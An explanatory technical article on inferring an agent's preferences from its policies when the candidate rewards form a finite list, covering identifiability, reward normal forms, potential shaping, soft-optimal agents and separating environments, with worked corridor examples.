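# Inferring an agent's preferences from its policies when the candidates are finite in number

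## What is inferred, from what, and why one policy may not settle it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's preferences from its behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal by those preferences. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward specified by a designer and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the inverse problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). By then, economists had studied much the same problem for more than a decade under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

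In much of this work, the unknown reward can be almost any assignment of numbers to situations. In the finite version of the problem, the observer starts with a finite list of candidate preferences, assumes that one of them is the true one, and tries to identify it.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives examples of typical observers: an economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher who sees which treatments physicians pick, and an engineer who watches expert pilots fly a helicopter. Each has a log of situations, actions and what happened next, but not the reward.

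A log of the agent's behaviour is enough for an observer who only wants to copy it, but preferences matter when circumstances are about to change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it, so past behaviour contains little evidence of what Danes would do under a low tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars, with a higher one on petrol, would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. That forecast depends on having recovered the right preferences, because a wrong set could fit behaviour under the old tax perfectly and still give bad predictions for the new one.

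### Environments, policies and optimal sets

The usual model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability for every state that could come next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The model also has a reward function and a discount factor g between 0 and 1, which makes rewards count for less the later they arrive.

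*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses "environment" to mean a Markov decision process without its reward function, so the discount factor is part of the environment. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) instead counts the discount factor among the agent's unknown preferences, which is the better convention when the observer is unsure how patient the agent is.

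A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. Its value is the expected total of discounted rewards. For an agent with preferences θ in environment E, the optimal set OPT(E, θ) contains every policy that no other policy beats from any starting state. This set always has at least one member and can have many, because policies can tie.

Suppose an agent at the entrance to a corridor can either collect a reward of 1 in one step or walk to a larger reward y at the far end. A reward reached at step n is multiplied by g^(n−1), with g = 0.8, so if the corridor is 3 steps long, the far reward is worth 0.8²y = 0.64y. The observer knows all of this except y, and the two candidates are y = 2 and y = 3. Walking the corridor is worth 1.28 if y = 2 and 1.92 if y = 3. Both are greater than 1, so the agent walks the corridor in either case, and the observer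 can't tell from its policy which candidate is correct.

Watching the agent again does not help, because it would walk the same corridor every time under either candidate. An optimal choice does not vary smoothly with the reward, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out for decision processes in general. Here, walking becomes the better choice once y passes 1/0.64 = 1.5625, and raising y further, even to a million, does not change what the agent does.

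### The task with a finite list

Write the candidate set as {θ₁, …, θ_L}. Each θ specifies a reward function and, where these are uncertain, a discount factor and an attitude to risk. The true candidate is θ*. In each of one or more environments E₁, …, E_m, the observer sees a policy π_i from OPT(E_i, θ*), the set of policies that are optimal in E_i under θ*. The observer then infers the set of candidates θ for which every observed π_i is also in OPT(E_i, θ). This set always contains θ*, so the only open question is how many other candidates it contains. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls the corresponding set the "feasible set" when the reward can be any function.

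In this set-up, the observer knows the agent's whole policy, including its choices in states it seldom visits. Amin and Singh make the same assumption but concede that it is too strong for many settings, where the observer sees only particular sequences of states and actions.

A candidate set is identifiable when the observer can rule out every candidate but the true one, whichever candidate that is and whichever of its optimal policies the agent follows. Rawat and Rust describe the general problem as inverting the calculation by which preferences and an environment determine a policy. Whether this is possible depends not only on the preferences but also on the other candidates, the environments the observer sees, and the decision model, meaning the assumed link from preferences to behaviour.

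The list of candidates is the simplest of these to vary. In the 3-step corridor, the set {2, 3} is not identifiable, but {1.2, 3} is, because a far reward of 1.2 is worth only 0.77 from the start and the agent would take the near reward instead. The corridor offers only one choice between two actions, so it can sort a list of any length into at most two groups. A candidate that makes the agent exactly indifferent between the two actions belongs to both groups.

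*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves from cell to cell, that have the same kinds of cell but different layouts. Teaching on one map leaves a strictly larger region of possible rewards than teaching on the other, and a reward learned on the less informative map can fail on the other. More feedback on the same map may not fix this. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) state more generally, in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that demonstrations in a single environment determine only some components of the reward, and that which components depends on the environment. For example, a reward in a room that the agent cannot reach does not affect its behaviour. They assume that the observer can choose among a finite set of environments. This is often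 realistic, since a robotics lab can easily change an object's mass or friction, while every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

The decision model is easier to overlook. Suppose the agent in the corridor is soft-optimal, meaning that it maximises reward plus an entropy bonus (extra reward for choosing randomly), so that better actions are more probable but none has probability zero. If the bonus has weight 1, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. The agent walks the corridor about 57% of the time with y = 2 and about 72% with y = 3. An observer who knew these probabilities exactly could tell the two candidates apart, which was not possible in the same corridor before.

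Cao and colleagues proved that even a soft-optimal policy in one environment leaves one number per state in the reward undetermined. Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k entries, but the policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. In the corridor, a candidate that assigns 1.28 to the first step in and nothing to the far end gives the same 57% as y = 2. Only a change of environment, such as a longer corridor, could distinguish the two.

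Even if the agent is exactly optimal, the decision model leaves open how it breaks ties. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that when several policies are optimal, what an observer can infer depends on how the agent chooses among them. At y = 1.5625, the two actions are equally good. If the observer knows that the agent mixes over all its optimal actions, an agent that always walks cannot have y = 1.5625, but if the agent may break ties in any way, that value remains possible. The paper also rules out by assumption some odd cases in which the agent's way of choosing a policy reveals extra information about its reward.

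Goal recognition is a neighbouring field in which the candidates are goals, not whole reward functions. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Two routes to the store take equally long, and this person habitually takes the one that starts north, through a park. An observer sees the person walk east. If the observer assumes only that people take shortest routes, the store and the workplace look about equally likely. If the observer has learned the habit, the workplace is the better guess. Elhadad and colleagues tested this on a 9 × 9 grid with agents that had built-in route preferences. Their recognisers, which learn a policy for each goal from earlier demonstrations, were nearly perfect, while a baseline that learned reward-maximising behaviour for each goal scored 0.3 to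 0.5 on F₁, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

### When a reward makes a policy optimal

To reach a verdict the observer has to test whether a given policy is optimal for a given reward. Ng and Russell found a compact condition for this. When rewards attach to states, a policy π is optimal exactly if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − gP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R is the list of rewards, one per state. P_a is a table whose row for each state gives the probabilities of the next state if the agent takes action a there. P_π is the same kind of table for an agent that follows π, and I is the identity matrix.

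The factor (I − gP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the policy. A state's value is its reward plus g times the expected value of the next state, so the vector of values V satisfies V = R + gP_πV. Solving for V gives the formula, and the inverse exists because g is less than 1. The formula expands to R + gP_πR + g²P_π²R + …, which is the reward now, plus the discounted expected reward one step later, and so on.

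Multiplying V by P_a gives, for each state, the expected value of the next state if the agent takes action a. Multiplying by P_π gives the same for the action that the policy prescribes. The condition therefore requires that the agent cannot gain in any state by departing from the policy for one step and then returning to it. By Bellman's optimality principle, if no single-step departure helps in any state, longer departures do not help either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a robot-learning lecture by Oh, derives the inequality along similar lines. The reward of the current state drops out of the comparison because the agent receives it whatever it does next.

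In the corridor, the only real choice is at the start. Walking leads to the first corridor cell, which has a value of 0.8 × 0.8 × y = 0.64y, and the other action leads to a state with a value of 1. For the policy of walking, the inequality at the start is 0.64y − 1 ≥ 0. In every other state, both actions lead to the same place, so the inequality reduces to 0 ≥ 0. The candidates y = 2 and y = 3 satisfy the inequality at the start by 0.28 and 0.92, while y = 1.2 fails by 0.23.

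If the near reward u is also unknown, the condition becomes 0.64y ≥ u, which holds for every pair (u, y) on a straight line through the origin or to one side of it. The general problem has the same form in more dimensions. Each alternative action in each state contributes one linear condition on R. Once the observer sets upper and lower bounds on the rewards, the reward functions that satisfy all the conditions form what Amin and Singh describe as a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid with no dents. If the bounds allow zero, the polytope contains the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under that reward.

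Ng and Russell called this multiplicity of solutions degeneracy, and they proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to choose one reward, but it may not be the true one. In the corridor, if the near reward is known to be 1 and y can be at most 10, the rule applied literally selects y = 10 whether the true value is 2, 3 or 9.

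With a finite list, the observer doesn't need such a rule. The observer puts each candidate's R into the inequality and keeps those that pass, which takes L checks per environment. Most of the computation is in solving the linear system for V, which Rawat and Rust put at the order of the cube of the number of states. Candidates with the same discount factor can share most of that work. Some candidates, such as two rewards that differ only in scale, pass or fail together in every environment, so no number of checks can distinguish them. The inequality also applies only if the agent maximizes expected reward. For a risk-averse candidate, the observer has to solve that candidate's decision problem and check whether the observed policy is among the solutions.

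### Why start from a list

Sometimes the problem supplies the finite list of candidates. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines goal recognition as ranking a finite set of possible goals, given a description of the domain, a starting state and a sequence of actions. Many goals are usually consistent with a short sequence. Since Harsanyi's work in 1967, game theorists have reasoned about players who may be one of several types. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, reports that beliefs over such a list can often converge on the right type after a few observations, if the list includes the true type or one sufficiently like it. A researcher with two rival theories of what motivates an animal or a customer also has a finite list.

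In other cases the observer makes the list by choosing a grid of values for a continuous quantity. Cheng and colleagues consider automated investment advice, where the adviser needs to know how a client feels about losses. Each of their candidates pairs a cost function with an attitude to risk, and the basic risk measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR at level k is the average cost over the worst fraction k of outcomes, so k = 1 gives the ordinary expectation and a smaller k means more risk aversion. A gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise has an expected cost of 1, but its CVaR at level 0.2 is 5. A grid of values for k gives a finite list, and the observer can extend it with weighted mixtures of CVaRs.

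Every version of the problem assumes that the list of candidates includes the true one. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) acknowledges that its definition of the task includes this assumption. Cheng and colleagues say they use a finite set mainly for simplicity, at an early stage of the work. They also believe that a well-constructed list doesn't need to include the true candidate, as long as it includes one that closely matches how the agent assesses risks.

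The corridor example supports them up to a point. Suppose the true y is 1.5 and the nearest candidate is 1.6. Walking is worth 0.96 to the agent, so it takes the near reward, which is worth 1. Under the candidate, walking is worth 1.024, so the agent should walk. An observer who rules out every candidate that the behaviour contradicts will therefore rule out the best one available. But if someone trusted that candidate and sent the agent down the corridor, the agent would lose only 0.04.

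## Drawing up the candidate set and removing duplicates

A list of candidates can contain the same preferences more than once, written with different numbers. If the observer starts by giving every entry equal probability, preferences listed three times start with three times the probability of preferences listed once. And if the two leading candidates are duplicates, a method that looks for an environment to separate them will fail, because no such environment exists.

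### Differences of scale and background reward

Amin and Singh distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability occurs when different sets of numbers describe the same incentives, and no experiment can remove it. Experimental unidentifiability occurs when candidates describe different incentives but lead to the same behaviour in the environment tested. The candidates y = 2 and y = 3 are experimentally unidentifiable in the 3-step corridor, but a 5-step corridor separates them. The far reward is then worth 0.82 if y = 2 and 1.23 if y = 3, while the near reward is worth 1, so the two candidates lead to different choices.

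Two reward functions on the same states are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same set of optimal policies in every environment with those states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Amin and Singh proved that when rewards depend only on states, R is equivalent to aR + c for any positive number a and any constant c. The proof uses Ng and Russell's test for optimality, which checks that no single-step departure from the policy increases the expected return. Adding c to every state's reward adds c/(1 − g) to every state's value, where g is the discount factor. The expected value of the next state changes by the same amount whichever action the agent takes, so the differences between actions stay the same. Multiplying R by a positive number multiplies those differences by the same number, which leaves their signs unchanged.

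The observer can convert each reward to a normal form, with minimum 0 and maximum 1, by subtracting the smallest entry and then dividing by the range. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1, 2, 3) and then (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

Two state rewards with different normal forms are never equivalent. Suppose the candidates are (0, 1/3, 1) and (0, 1/2, 1). The observer builds an environment in which one action always leads to the middle state, and the other leads to the best state with probability 0.4 and to the worst with probability 0.6. The gamble is worth 0.4 per step, which is more than 1/3 but less than 1/2, so an agent with the first reward takes it and an agent with the second does not. Amin and Singh use this construction to prove that two state rewards are equivalent if and only if their normal forms match.

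Removing duplicates can make even a small list much shorter. If each of three states can have a reward of 0, 1 or 2, there are 27 candidates. Three are constant, and the other 24 have only 12 distinct normal forms.

Both operations are harmless only under certain conditions. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of work on route and activity choice, warns that adding a constant is harmless only if episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. A traveller who loses 1 point per minute until reaching home will hurry. If 2 points are added for every minute of travel, the traveller gains 1 point per minute and does best by never arriving. The shift is harmless again if being at home also earns the extra 2 points per minute forever.

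Scaling the rewards can change the policy of a soft-optimal agent. In the 3-step corridor with y = 2, doubling both rewards raises the chance of walking from 57% to 64%, unless the weight of the entropy bonus doubles too. An observer who knows the weight should therefore not rescale the candidates.

The normal form also applies to risk-averse agents. Cheng and colleagues rescale their candidates' costs to run from 0 to 1, because the risk measures they use respond to shifts and positive scaling just as an expectation does. They also require at least three different cost levels, because candidates with different attitudes to risk can be duplicates when there are only two.

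### Constant rewards

Like the all-zero reward, a constant reward c makes every policy optimal, because each has the value c/(1 − g). The agent therefore has zero regret under this candidate whatever it does, and no number of experiments in any environments can rule the candidate out. A method that scores candidates by regret will always rank it at least as high as the true reward.

Amin and Singh show that no algorithm can reliably identify both an indifferent agent, whose reward is constant, and agents with other rewards. The indifferent agent may behave exactly as if it had some other reward R, so an algorithm guaranteed to recognise it would get the agent with reward R wrong. Their definition of successful identification makes an exception for constant rewards, and with a finite list of candidates the simplest course is to leave them out. A soft-optimal agent with a constant reward, however,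 would choose all its actions equally often, and the observer can test that prediction like any other.

### Potential shaping

When rewards can depend on the action as well as the state, there are more duplicates. Ng, Harada and Russell described the main family, called potential shaping, in 1999. Take any function f that gives each state a number, and define a new reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + f(s) − g E[f(s′)],

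where s′ is the next state and E is the average over the transition probabilities. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the expected extra reward is the average of

f(s₀) − g f(s₁) + g[f(s₁) − g f(s₂)] + g²[f(s₂) − g f(s₃)] + …

After n steps, everything cancels except f(s₀) and gⁿf(sₙ), and the second term shrinks to zero as n grows. Every policy's value from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, f(s₀), so the same policies remain optimal.

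Suppose there are two states, A and B, and in each the agent can stay or switch to the other. Let g = 0.8, f(A) = 0 and f(B) = 5. The original reward r is 1 for any action in B and 0 for any action in A.

| Reward | Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| r′ | 0 | −4 | 2 | 6 |

Under both r and r′, the best policy is to go to B and stay there, even though r′ seems to describe an agent that dislikes going to B and is keen to leave it. Staying in B is worth 5 under r and 10 under r′, while leaving once and coming back is worth 4.2 under r and 9.2 under r′. Leaving lowers the value by 0.8 in both cases, so the regrets are also the same.

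Now suppose that switching works only one time in four. Under r, the agent should still try to leave A and stay in B. Under r′, with the numbers in the table unchanged, each attempt to leave A gives a reward of −4 and each attempt to leave B gives 6, so the agent should do the opposite and stay in A but keep trying to leave B. The two candidates were duplicates only for the old transition probabilities. With the new ones, shaping r by the same f would give −1 for trying to leave A and 3 for trying to leave B, instead of −4 and 6.

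The candidate that gave 1.28 for the first step into the corridor and nothing at the far end was also a shaped duplicate of y = 2, but only when the corridor was 3 steps long.

The form of the candidates' rewards also matters. If a reward can depend on the state the agent reaches, the observer can shape it by adding f(s) − g f(s′), without averaging over next states. This expression contains no transition probabilities, so the new reward is a duplicate of the original in every environment with the same discount factor. In the example, the agent would lose 4 only when it reaches B, not when it tries and fails.

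If rewards depend only on the current state, shaping can change them in far fewer ways, because f(s) − g E[f(s′)] must then be the same for every action. In the two-state example, this forces f(A) = f(B), so shaping only adds a constant to the reward.

### What different kinds of data leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to a reward cannot be detected from each kind of data. They assume one fixed environment, unlimited data and rewards that may depend on the next state. Dependence on the next state adds another source of duplicates, which they call S′-redistribution, where reward moves between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 10 and 0 are equivalent to 5 and 5 for an agent that maximises expected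 reward.

| What the observer sees | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| All the optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state, including scaling, shaping and redistribution |
| A soft-optimal policy | Shaping and redistribution |
| Exact total reward of each complete path | Shaping with f = 0 in every starting state; rewards the agent can never reach |
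| Choices between lotteries over complete paths | Scaling; shaping with f equal in all starting states; rewards the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of path segments | Rewards of impossible transitions |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones, because the error rate shows how much the options differ in reward. Suppose a person compares a single step with a segment of no steps, and the odds of choosing the step are the exponential of its reward. If the person chooses the step 73% of the time, its reward is 1. Error-free comparisons would show only that the reward is positive. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and real people are unlikely to follow the formula exactly.

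Redistribution can greatly change an action's average reward when the environment changes. The action with two equally likely outcomes has an average reward of 5. Rewards of −170 and 180 also average 5, but if the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, the average becomes −100. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any action whose outcome probabilities change and any average you choose, some duplicate of the true reward gives the action that average in the new environment. An observer with a finite list faces this problem only if the list contains two rewards that differ by redistribution. Writing rewards as functions of the state and action rules out redistribution, but it assumes that the agent doesn't care which outcome follows, except for how the outcome affects what it can do next.

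### How finely to space the list

When the list is a grid over several quantities, the number of candidates grows quickly. Cheng and colleagues combined three cost functions, four CVaR levels and three weights on the ordinary expectation to get 36 candidates. For a reward on ten states, even if the observer knows which state is best and which is worst, giving the other eight values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 produces 11⁸ candidates, more than 200 million.

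A finer grid also makes neighbouring candidates harder to tell apart. Raising y from 2 to 2.1 makes a soft-optimal agent only 1.6 percentage points more likely to walk the 3-step corridor, compared with 14.5 points for raising it from 2 to 3. For a 5% chance of error either way, the observer needs to watch about 115 choices to tell 2 from 3, and nearly 11,000 to tell 2 from 2.1.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that, for soft-optimal agents whose reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. It also proves that, when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. Halving the spacing of a grid therefore means that it takes about four times as many demonstrations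 to tell neighbouring candidates apart. The paper's measure of error gives little weight to differences that barely affect behaviour, so some neighbours will take many more.

Fine grids can require far fewer experiments if the agent is exactly optimal and the observer can build any environment. Amin and Singh offer the agent a choice between each state and a gamble on the best and worst states, then adjust the odds by binary search for all states in parallel. Halving the grid spacing takes about one more experiment.

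However, the observer may be unable to get extra precision if the choice of environments is restricted. For example, if the observer can change only the length of the corridor, the candidates y = 2 and y = 2.4 are duplicates, because an agent with either reward walks corridors of up to 4 steps and refuses longer ones.

With a coarse grid, even the nearest candidate can be some way from the truth, but the loss from acting on it has a simple bound. Suppose rewards are in normal form, the discount factor g is known, and the grid has spacing h. Some candidate is then within h/2 of the true reward in every state, so any policy's value under that candidate differs from its true value by at most (h/2)/(1 − g). The error can be positive for one policy and negative for another, so the largest possible loss from choosing the wrong policy is h/(1 − g). No policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − g), so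 a spacing of 0.1 loses at most a tenth of that maximum. If the eventual use can tolerate such a loss, there is little reason to use a finer grid.

Equal steps in a parameter can have very unequal effects. Cheng and colleagues justify using a grid of risk attitudes partly on the grounds that CVaR changes continuously with its level, and in one experiment they used 21 evenly spaced levels from 0.1 to 0.9. For the earlier gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.1, CVaR falls from 10 to 7.1 between levels 0.1 and 0.14, but only from 1.16 to 1.11 between 0.86 and 0.9. For gambles like this, the observer would do better to put more candidates at low levels and fewer at high ones.

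### Merging the candidates

When the observer can use any environment, two state rewards are duplicates exactly when their normal forms match. For rewards that depend on actions, the observer also has to check for shaping, and choosing one standard member of each family of shaped duplicates helps. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the logarithm of the soft-optimal policy, which is a reward in the same family. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) instead imposes a normalisation that only one member satisfies.

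For a finite list, a convenient choice is to pick a reference action and shape every candidate so that this action's reward is zero in every state. Let V₀(s) be the value of taking the reference action forever, starting from s. The standard form is

D(s, a) = r(s, a) + g E[V₀(s′)] − V₀(s),

which is what the agent gains by taking action a once before going back to the reference action. Two candidates differ only by shaping exactly when they have the same D. In the two-state example, with "stay" as the reference action, both r and r′ give 4 for switching from A and −4 for switching from B. When switching works only one time in four, r gives 1 and −1, while r′ gives −2 and 2.

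Kang discusses a related device from economics, the anchor action, which goes back to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and assumes that the true reward of one action is known. Using a reference action to compare candidates does not require this assumption, because it only changes how the observer writes the candidates down.

If the candidates are different weightings of the same features, the observer can find all the duplicates in an environment at once. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for a soft-optimal agent, whether a change in weights leaves behaviour the same does not depend on the starting weights. The observer therefore needs to find these behaviour-preserving changes only once, and can then merge any candidates whose weights differ by one of them.

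The whole procedure for an exactly optimal agent is as follows.

1. Decide whether rewards depend on states, on states and actions, or also on the next state, and write every candidate in that form. If they depend on the next state, replace them in each environment by their averages for each state and action, provided that the candidate maximises expected reward.
2. Delete constant rewards.
3. Put state rewards into normal form, and merge candidates that have the same reward, discount factor and attitude to risk.
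4. For other candidates that maximise expected reward, compute D in each available environment. Delete a candidate if D is zero everywhere in all of them, since it is a constant reward in disguise. Merge two candidates with the same discount factor if, in every environment, one D is a positive multiple of the other. Do not apply this step to risk-averse candidates, because the CVaR of a sum is generally not the sum of the CVaRs.
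5. Add up the starting probabilities of merged candidates, and keep a record of which ones were merged, because a new environment may separate them.

If the agent is soft-optimal with a known entropy bonus, the observer keeps constant rewards on the list and merges expected-reward candidates only if their D tables are equal, not just proportional.

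## Checking whether one environment separates the candidates

After removing the duplicates, the observer can check whether a given environment can tell the remaining candidates apart. This takes no data, because the observer can work out in advance what an agent with each candidate's preferences would do there.

### Comparing optimal sets

The observer solves the environment once for each candidate, which gives the value of every action in every state, and marks the actions with the highest value in each state. For a candidate that maximises expected reward, a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only marked actions in every state. The observer can therefore compare two candidates' sets of optimal policies by comparing their marked actions state by state.

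If the marked actions are the same in every state, the two sets of optimal policies are equal, and observing an optimal agent in this environment can't distinguish the candidates. If at least one state has no action marked for both candidates, the sets are disjoint, because no policy can be optimal for both in that state. In every other case the sets overlap, so the candidates share some optimal policies but not all. An environment where the sets are disjoint is called a separating environment for that pair (some papers say "distinguishing environment"). Checking every pair in a list of 36 candidates requires 36 solutions, one for each candidate, and 630 comparisons, one for each pair. The comparisons take little computation.

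Adding a side door to the 3-step corridor gives the agent two decisions. After one step in, the agent can take the door for an immediate reward of z, or go on to the far end, where the reward is y. The near reward is still 1 and the discount factor g is still 0.8. At the door, going on is worth 0.8y. At the entrance, walking in is worth 0.8 times the larger of z and 0.8y.

| Candidate | y | z | Near reward / walk in | Best at the entrance | Door / go on | Best at the door |
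|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 / 1.28 | Walk in | 1 / 1.6 | Go on |
| θ₂ | 3 | 1 | 1 / 1.92 | Walk in | 1 / 2.4 | Go on |
| θ₃ | 2 | 1.6 | 1 / 1.28 | Walk in | 1.6 / 1.6 | Either |
| θ₄ | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 / 0.96 | Near reward | 1.2 / 0.96 | Door |

The six comparisons come out as follows.

| | θ₂ | θ₃ | θ₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | Equal | Overlapping | Disjoint |
| θ₂ | | Overlapping | Disjoint |
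| θ₃ | | | Disjoint |

θ₃ and θ₄ can agree at the door, but they disagree at the entrance, and one disagreement is enough.

If θ₄ is true, the observer will always find that out. If θ₁ is true, the agent walks in and goes on, which is also optimal under θ₂ and θ₃, so the observer can't rule out any of the three. If θ₃ is true, what the observer learns depends on how the agent breaks the tie at the door. The observer can rule out θ₁ and θ₂ if the agent ever takes the door, but neither if it always goes on. A candidate set is identifiable only if the observer succeeds in every such case, so every pair of candidates must have disjoint sets of optimal policies.

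An observer who knows how the agent breaks ties can sometimes separate candidates that overlap, as in the plain corridor at y = 1.5625. Without that knowledge, the observer should treat overlapping pairs as unseparated.

Small mistakes by the agent have a similar effect to ties. Under θ₄, walking in is worth only 0.04 less than the best action. If the agent may accept actions worth up to 0.05 less than the best, the observer has to mark every action within that margin. An agent with θ₄ might then walk in and take the door, which is also optimal under θ₃, so θ₃ and θ₄ are no longer disjoint. θ₄ stays separate from θ₁ and θ₂, because they disagree with it at the door by much wider margins. Some tolerance is necessary anyway, because rounding errors in the solver can break an exact tie.

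The test also assumes that the observer sees the whole policy. For example, a fifth candidate with y = 1.2 and z = 0.5 would differ from θ₄ at the door, where it makes going on the better choice, so their optimal sets would be disjoint. But under both candidates the agent takes the near reward and never reaches the door. An observer who sees only the agent's path should count disagreements only in states the agent reaches, or start the agent at the door.

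### Why exact optimality leaves many pairs together

Several candidates can easily share an optimal policy, because each policy is optimal for a whole region of rewards. The corridor with a door has only four deterministic policies, and at least one of them is optimal for each candidate. So in any list of five candidates, at least two share an optimal policy.

Larger environments have far more policies. Ten states with four actions each allow more than a million, so there are rarely too few policies to separate the candidates. But similar candidates tend to fall in the same region. In the corridor without a door, if the candidates are the integers y = 1 to 10, the agent walks for every candidate except y = 1, so 36 of the 45 pairs have equal optimal sets.

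Cao and colleagues trace this difficulty to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on optimal control. An observer of an exactly optimal agent learns only that its actions maximise value, and may not learn whether other actions would too. The agent's behaviour always fits a reward function that gives the same positive amount for any action the agent was seen to take in each state and zero for all others.

### What a soft-optimal policy determines

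The observer can learn much more from a soft-optimal agent, because the probability of each action depends on how much better or worse it is than the others. Let λ be the weight of the entropy bonus, often called the temperature, and let V(s) be the agent's value in state s, including future bonuses. The probability of action a is then

π(a|s) = exp{[r(s, a) + g E[V(s′)] − V(s)]/λ}.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

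r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − g E[V(s′)].

The observer knows λ, g, the policy and the transition probabilities, so the only unknown on the right is V. Cao and colleagues proved that for any function v that gives each state a number, exactly one reward has v as its value function and the observed policy as its soft-optimal policy. Substituting v for V gives that reward.

The main step in the proof is to show that v is the value function of the reward it generates. Because g is less than 1, the difference between the true value function and v can't be negative at its lowest point or positive at its highest, so it must be zero everywhere.

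If two rewards give the same policy, subtracting one formula from the other cancels the logarithm term and leaves w(s) − g E[w(s′)], where w is the difference between the two value functions. This remainder is potential shaping, which never changes a soft-optimal policy, so two rewards give the same policy if and only if they differ by shaping. Kang states the result in this form and credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving it for economists' models in 2002.

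The four candidates show how much the decision model matters. The table below gives their policies for λ = 1, with two equivalent actions in every state where the agent has no real choice. The last two columns give the standard form D, with the near reward and the door as reference actions.

| Candidate | Chance of walking in | Chance of going on at the door | D for walking in | D for going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
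| θ₁ | 52% | 65% | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| θ₂ | 63% | 80% | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| θ₃ | 57% | 50% | 0.28 | 0 |
| θ₄ | 47% | 44% | −0.04 | −0.24 |

All four policies differ, including those of θ₁ and θ₂, which had equal optimal sets under exact optimality. This follows from the D tables, since no two of them match. An observer who has already merged candidates with equal D tables in this environment therefore needs no further check.

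### Why one environment is usually enough for a finite list

To find a duplicate of θ₁, suppose that the near reward is also unknown. Raising the near reward by 0.8, the door's reward by 1 and the far reward by 1.25 makes every route worth 0.8 more at the entrance, which leaves the agent's choices unchanged. A candidate with rewards of 1.8, 2 and 3.25 therefore has the same policy as θ₁, whose rewards are 1, 1 and 2. Larger or smaller changes in the same proportions also preserve the policy. All the duplicates of θ₁ therefore lie on one straight line in the three-dimensional space of rewards, and the environment fails to separate another candidate from θ₁ only if that candidate is on the line.

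The same reasoning applies to any environment, because shaping can vary only one number per state. With 10 states and 4 actions, the duplicates of a reward fill 10 of 40 dimensions. If two candidates are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that they are duplicates is zero. A finite list has only finitely many pairs, so with probability one it contains no duplicates. A list in general position is therefore identifiable from a single environment if the agent is soft-optimal.

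State rewards give the candidates less room to differ, because they have only one number per state. A randomly drawn list is still identifiable as long as the choice of action changes the probabilities of the next state in at least one state. Without that, the argument fails. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. An agent that gets 10 more in one state than in the others can't affect how often it reaches that state, so it acts at random, just as it would with a constant reward.

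The observer should still run the test because real candidates are not drawn at random. People choose round numbers and deliberately make some candidates similar. The observer should also write the list before seeing the behaviour, because anyone who has seen a soft-optimal policy can construct a reward that fits it as perfectly as the true one does. Setting v to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula gives such a reward, λ log π(a|s). It describes an agent that likes each action just as much as its frequency suggests and has no reason to think about the future. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent.

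Two policies can also differ so slightly that they are almost impossible to tell apart, as with the policies of neighbouring candidates on a fine grid. The observer should therefore record the size of the difference for each pair, as well as whether there is one.

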